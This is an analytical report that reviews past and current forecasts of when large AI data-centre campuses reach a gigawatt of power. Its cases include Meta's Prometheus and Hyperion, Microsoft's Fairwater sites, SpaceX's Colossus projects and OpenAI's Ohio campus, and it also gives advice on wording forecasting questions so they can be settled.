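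The forecast for Fairwater Atlanta was wrong mainly about the site's size. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of Microsoft's four buildings opened on 14 June, three months later than forecast. But the four buildings together need only 763 MW, so the delay does not explain why the site fell short of a gigawatt. If Microsoft also takes the two buildings under construction there, and they match the first four, the total would rise to about 1,145 MW.

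Prometheus had both problems. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's earlier projection that the site would grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. The 319 MW probably belonged to ordinary data centres that Epoch AI stopped counting as part of the site in April. Without them, the projection falls to about 1,041 MW. The current timeline reaches 1,042 MW in July 2027, when the last of three halls rented from Vantage is due. On this reading, the narrower boundary explains 319 MW of the 549 MW shortfall, and delayed halls explain the other 230 MW.

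With the old boundary, Prometheus would have passed a gigawatt around 30 November, six months late. The choice of boundary matters for judging Meta as well as Epoch AI. According to Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center*, Meta's chief executive planned to launch a one-gigawatt Prometheus in 2026. Meta may have narrowly met that target if it counts the older buildings.

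### A forecast for Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how much accounting for power supply can change a forecast. Crews began clearing the land on 20 December 2024. If Hyperion took as long as New Carlisle or Abilene, it would reach a gigawatt of total facility power between February and May 2027.

The next step is to check what the site needs and when each part could be ready, because the last part to be ready sets the date. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026, which projects 2,064 MW of IT power in nine buildings. If the buildings have equal IT power and the peak PUE is 1.2, four are enough for a gigawatt of total facility power.

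| Requirement | Evidence | When it could support a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Three complete in September 2026, two more close behind | Early 2027 |
| Cooling | Nearly complete at the same five buildings | Early 2027 |
| Chips | About 365,000 needed, at 2.28 kW each | 2027, if Meta has them on order |
| Power | Two gas plants, 1,508 MW in total | End of 2028 |

Chip supply is unlikely to be the limit. By Epoch AI's estimates, SpaceX brought at least 220,000 GB300s into service at Colossus 2 in about ten weeks, and at that pace Hyperion's first 365,000 would take about four months. Permits matter mainly for the gas plants, because a missing air permit can leave finished buildings without electricity, as at Project Jupiter.

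Entergy Louisiana, the utility, expects both plants to be operating by the end of 2028. If they are equal in size, each has a capacity of 754 MW, so Hyperion could not reach a gigawatt until both were finished, unless it got power from elsewhere.

Meta's record at Prometheus suggests it could open Hyperion sooner by building gas plants there. Epoch AI saw outlines for gas turbines at Prometheus in October 2025, and about 69 percent of one 200 MW plant was running by 31 August 2026. Hyperion would need five or six such plants, which could be running by late 2027 if Meta started building them now. However, the plants might not be ready when the buildings are. Some tents at Prometheus looked complete in August but still needed a power plant.

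A reasonable forecast is a 10 percent chance that Hyperion reaches a gigawatt by the end of 2027, 50 percent by early 2029 and 90 percent by the middle of 2030. These probabilities are judgements. The median is slightly later than the utility's date because the 2026 forecasts were all too early. If the 25-month wait ran 1.4 times as long, Hyperion would reach a gigawatt in November 2029, well inside the 10 to 90 percent range. The forecast should move earlier if temporary turbines receive a permit, and later if an image from early 2028 shows no turbines at the two planned plants.

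Epoch AI's forecast for Hyperion has changed quickly. In September, it expected the site to have 1,676 MW of IT power on 1 January 2028. It now expects none until the end of 2028, then 1,117 MW, and the full 2,064 MW at the end of 2029. Images showed steady construction in the meantime, so this looks like a revised view of the power supply rather than slower building.

### Writing a question that can be settled

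Forecasting sites and prediction markets host questions about data-centre capacity, and the wording of these questions shows how easily two people can forecast different things. Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) asks about the largest American data centre planned for completion by the end of 2030, according to Epoch AI. The organisers will settle the answer by reading the "Power (MW)" column at a specified hour, so later revisions won't count.

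The word "announced" is misleading, though, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started. A much larger campus could be announced without affecting the result. The type of power could also have affected the answer, because Epoch AI defines "Power (MW)" as total facility power but ranks the largest sites by IT power. Fairwater Wisconsin led with 3,328 MW when the question opened. It is now projected to have 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2,716 MW in total, so the lowest option, "Less than 3,000 MW", is the likely answer by either measure.

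Manifold's *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?* counts a facility only after 30 days of continuous operation, a useful rule because it would exclude most commissioning tests. But its title refers to "capacity", while its rules count "power draw", which is a different measure.

A question about OpenAI has more serious gaps. In *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have*, FutureSearch forecasts that about 2.2 GW will be "operational" by the end of 2027, but notes that it is unclear whether capacity hosted by Microsoft or CoreWeave should count. Abilene and Microsoft's two Fairwater sites together had about 2.36 GW of total facility power in late November 2026. OpenAI is a likely user of the Fairwater sites, but its share is unknown. Depending on how much of their capacity counts, the forecast could already be too low or still be reasonable.

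The question can be rewritten as follows:

> Will OpenAI be the sole confirmed user of at least 2,000 MW of fully operational IT power on 31 December 2027, according to Epoch AI?

It also needs rules for settling it:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Power figure | The "IT power (MW)" column in Epoch AI's timelines |
| Boundary | Sites where Epoch AI is "confident" that OpenAI is a user and lists no other user |
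| Stage | All the counted computers are available for work, as shown by an image, a meter reading or a company statement |
| Threshold | 2,000 MW or more, without rounding up |
| Date | Operational by 31 December 2027, on evidence published by 31 March 2028 |
| Source | A copy of the database saved on 31 March 2028 |
| Revisions | Changes made before the copy count, including corrections to 2027, and later ones don't |
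| Missing data | If Epoch AI stops publishing the column, the last saved copy applies |

The requirement for evidence matters because Epoch AI's "current" figures can rise on a date it set in advance. Its September data listed New Carlisle's 1,037 MW as a future value for 19 October, and the November ranking counted it as current. Epoch AI's data from around June had dated the same increase to 21 June. Prometheus's figure rose from 471 to 676 MW in the same way on 30 November, a date taken from plans for its gas plants. If a question is settled by the current figure alone, forecasts could be scored against Epoch AI's own forecast.

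The choice of threshold also affects how reliable the answer will be. If a site is estimated at 1,037 MW, the error in such estimates leaves close to an even chance that the true figure is below a gigawatt. It may be easier to settle whether a site has reached 1.5 GW or has a specified number of finished buildings.

### Plans for 2027 and later

The power figures for the largest current plans don't all measure the same thing. The table converts them to IT power, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4 for figures that include or may include cooling.

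| Plan | Stated size | What it measures | IT power | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.26 GW | IT power | 2.26 GW | One building open, ten to come |
| SpaceX in 2027 | 10–13 GW | Unclear | 7–13 GW | 3.6 GW under construction |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | 10 GW | New energy infrastructure | About 7 GW | Lease signed |
| Colossus 3 | 6 GW | Requested supply | About 4.3 GW | Awaiting a county vote |

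Epoch AI projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will have 737 MW of IT power in February 2027 and 2,263 MW on 13 May 2028. The second date assumes that nine more buildings will take two years from May 2026, when crews were grading the land for them. New Carlisle shows that a company can build this quickly. Microsoft has been slower, taking 33 months from land clearing for its first building in Wisconsin and 30 for its first pair in Atlanta. At that pace, the nine buildings would open between November 2028 and February 2029.

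Those nine average about 170 MW of IT power each, so opening just one would raise the site's total facility power from 884 to roughly 1,090 MW. If Microsoft opens them in stages, the site could pass a gigawatt in early 2028. The full 2,263 MW looks more likely in 2029. Epoch AI has already moved its completion date once, from September 2027, and Microsoft has redesigned this part of the campus.

**SpaceX in 2027.** SpaceX has raised its target from 10 GW to about 13 GW, which Knuhtsen and colleagues consider possible. They report 3.6 GW under construction and have identified more than 9 GW of capacity in total, including sites at SpaceX's Starbase campus in Texas. They expect one new building near Memphis to take about four months to build. If SpaceX can keep building at that pace, even a site it starts next summer could open in 2027.

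Power is the main reason for doubt. Knuhtsen and colleagues count just over 8 GW under Musk's control, which is less than the data-centre capacity they expect and far less than 13 GW. They note that SpaceX now builds sites so fast that it often finds the power supply during construction. SpaceX would have to add capacity much faster to meet even the lower target. Colossus 2 added about 1 GW of IT power in the 13 months to late November 2026. SpaceX would need to add about 5.5 GW of IT power in the next 13 months to reach 10 GW, if that figure is total facility power and includes the existing Memphis sites.

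The chips and buildings for the full plan would cost between $350 billion and $490 billion at Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that all American AI data centres together will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 13 GW would be roughly half of that. Musk's companies have also secured power well before they could use it. Bisnow reported in 2025 that xAI had secured enough power to deploy more than a gigawatt at Colossus 2 within the quarter, but the site did not reach a gigawatt until the following spring at the earliest. A total of 3 to 6 GW of IT power at the end of 2027 seems more likely than SpaceX's target.

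Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August for a campus at a former uranium plant in Ohio. The first 800 MW of computing capacity is due in 2028, and construction should run through 2032. With cooling, the first stage could need more than a gigawatt.

The project has the committed customer that Crusoe's Wyoming campus lacked, and Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW. If clearing had begun on the day OpenAI announced the lease, the intervals from clearing to a gigawatt at New Carlisle and Abilene suggest the site would reach a gigawatt between September 2028 and January 2029. That makes 2028 feasible but leaves no room for delay, and SB Energy also has to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. At Milam, another SB Energy site for OpenAI, Epoch AI expects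 full operation 21 months after OpenAI's date. A similar delay in Ohio would move the first stage to 2030, so late 2028 to 2030 is a sensible range.

Finishing all 10 GW by 2032 would be harder. After the first stage, SB Energy would have to add about 1.6 GW of IT power every year for four years. Colossus 2, the fastest site so far, has grown by about 0.9 GW a year.

On 27 November, Musk announced the name Colossus 3 for a campus that SpaceX has proposed in Cochise County, Arizona. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), the county's planning commission is due to vote on 9 December, although the state's attorney general has asked for a delay. State agencies must also review the application, and Arizona's utility regulator must approve the electricity agreements.

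The $50 billion cost given in one local report is consistent with a real 6 GW design if it covers only the buildings and electrical equipment. Epoch AI prices these at $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $51 billion for 4.3 GW. SpaceX would need more than $100 billion on top of that for computers.

SpaceX builds quickly, has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades and plans dry cooling, which should ease objections over water. But the local utility can't yet generate 6 GW. A local radio station reported that the site would run on gas turbines until the utility can, but SpaceX has not confirmed this. If clearing began in January 2027, the site would reach its first gigawatt in early 2028 at the pace of Colossus 2, or in mid-2029 at the pace of Abilene. Colossus 2 had the advantage of an existing warehouse, and Colossus 3 has no approvals yet, so mid-2028 to 2030 is more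 realistic if the county approves the project. The campus can contribute little to SpaceX's target for 2027.
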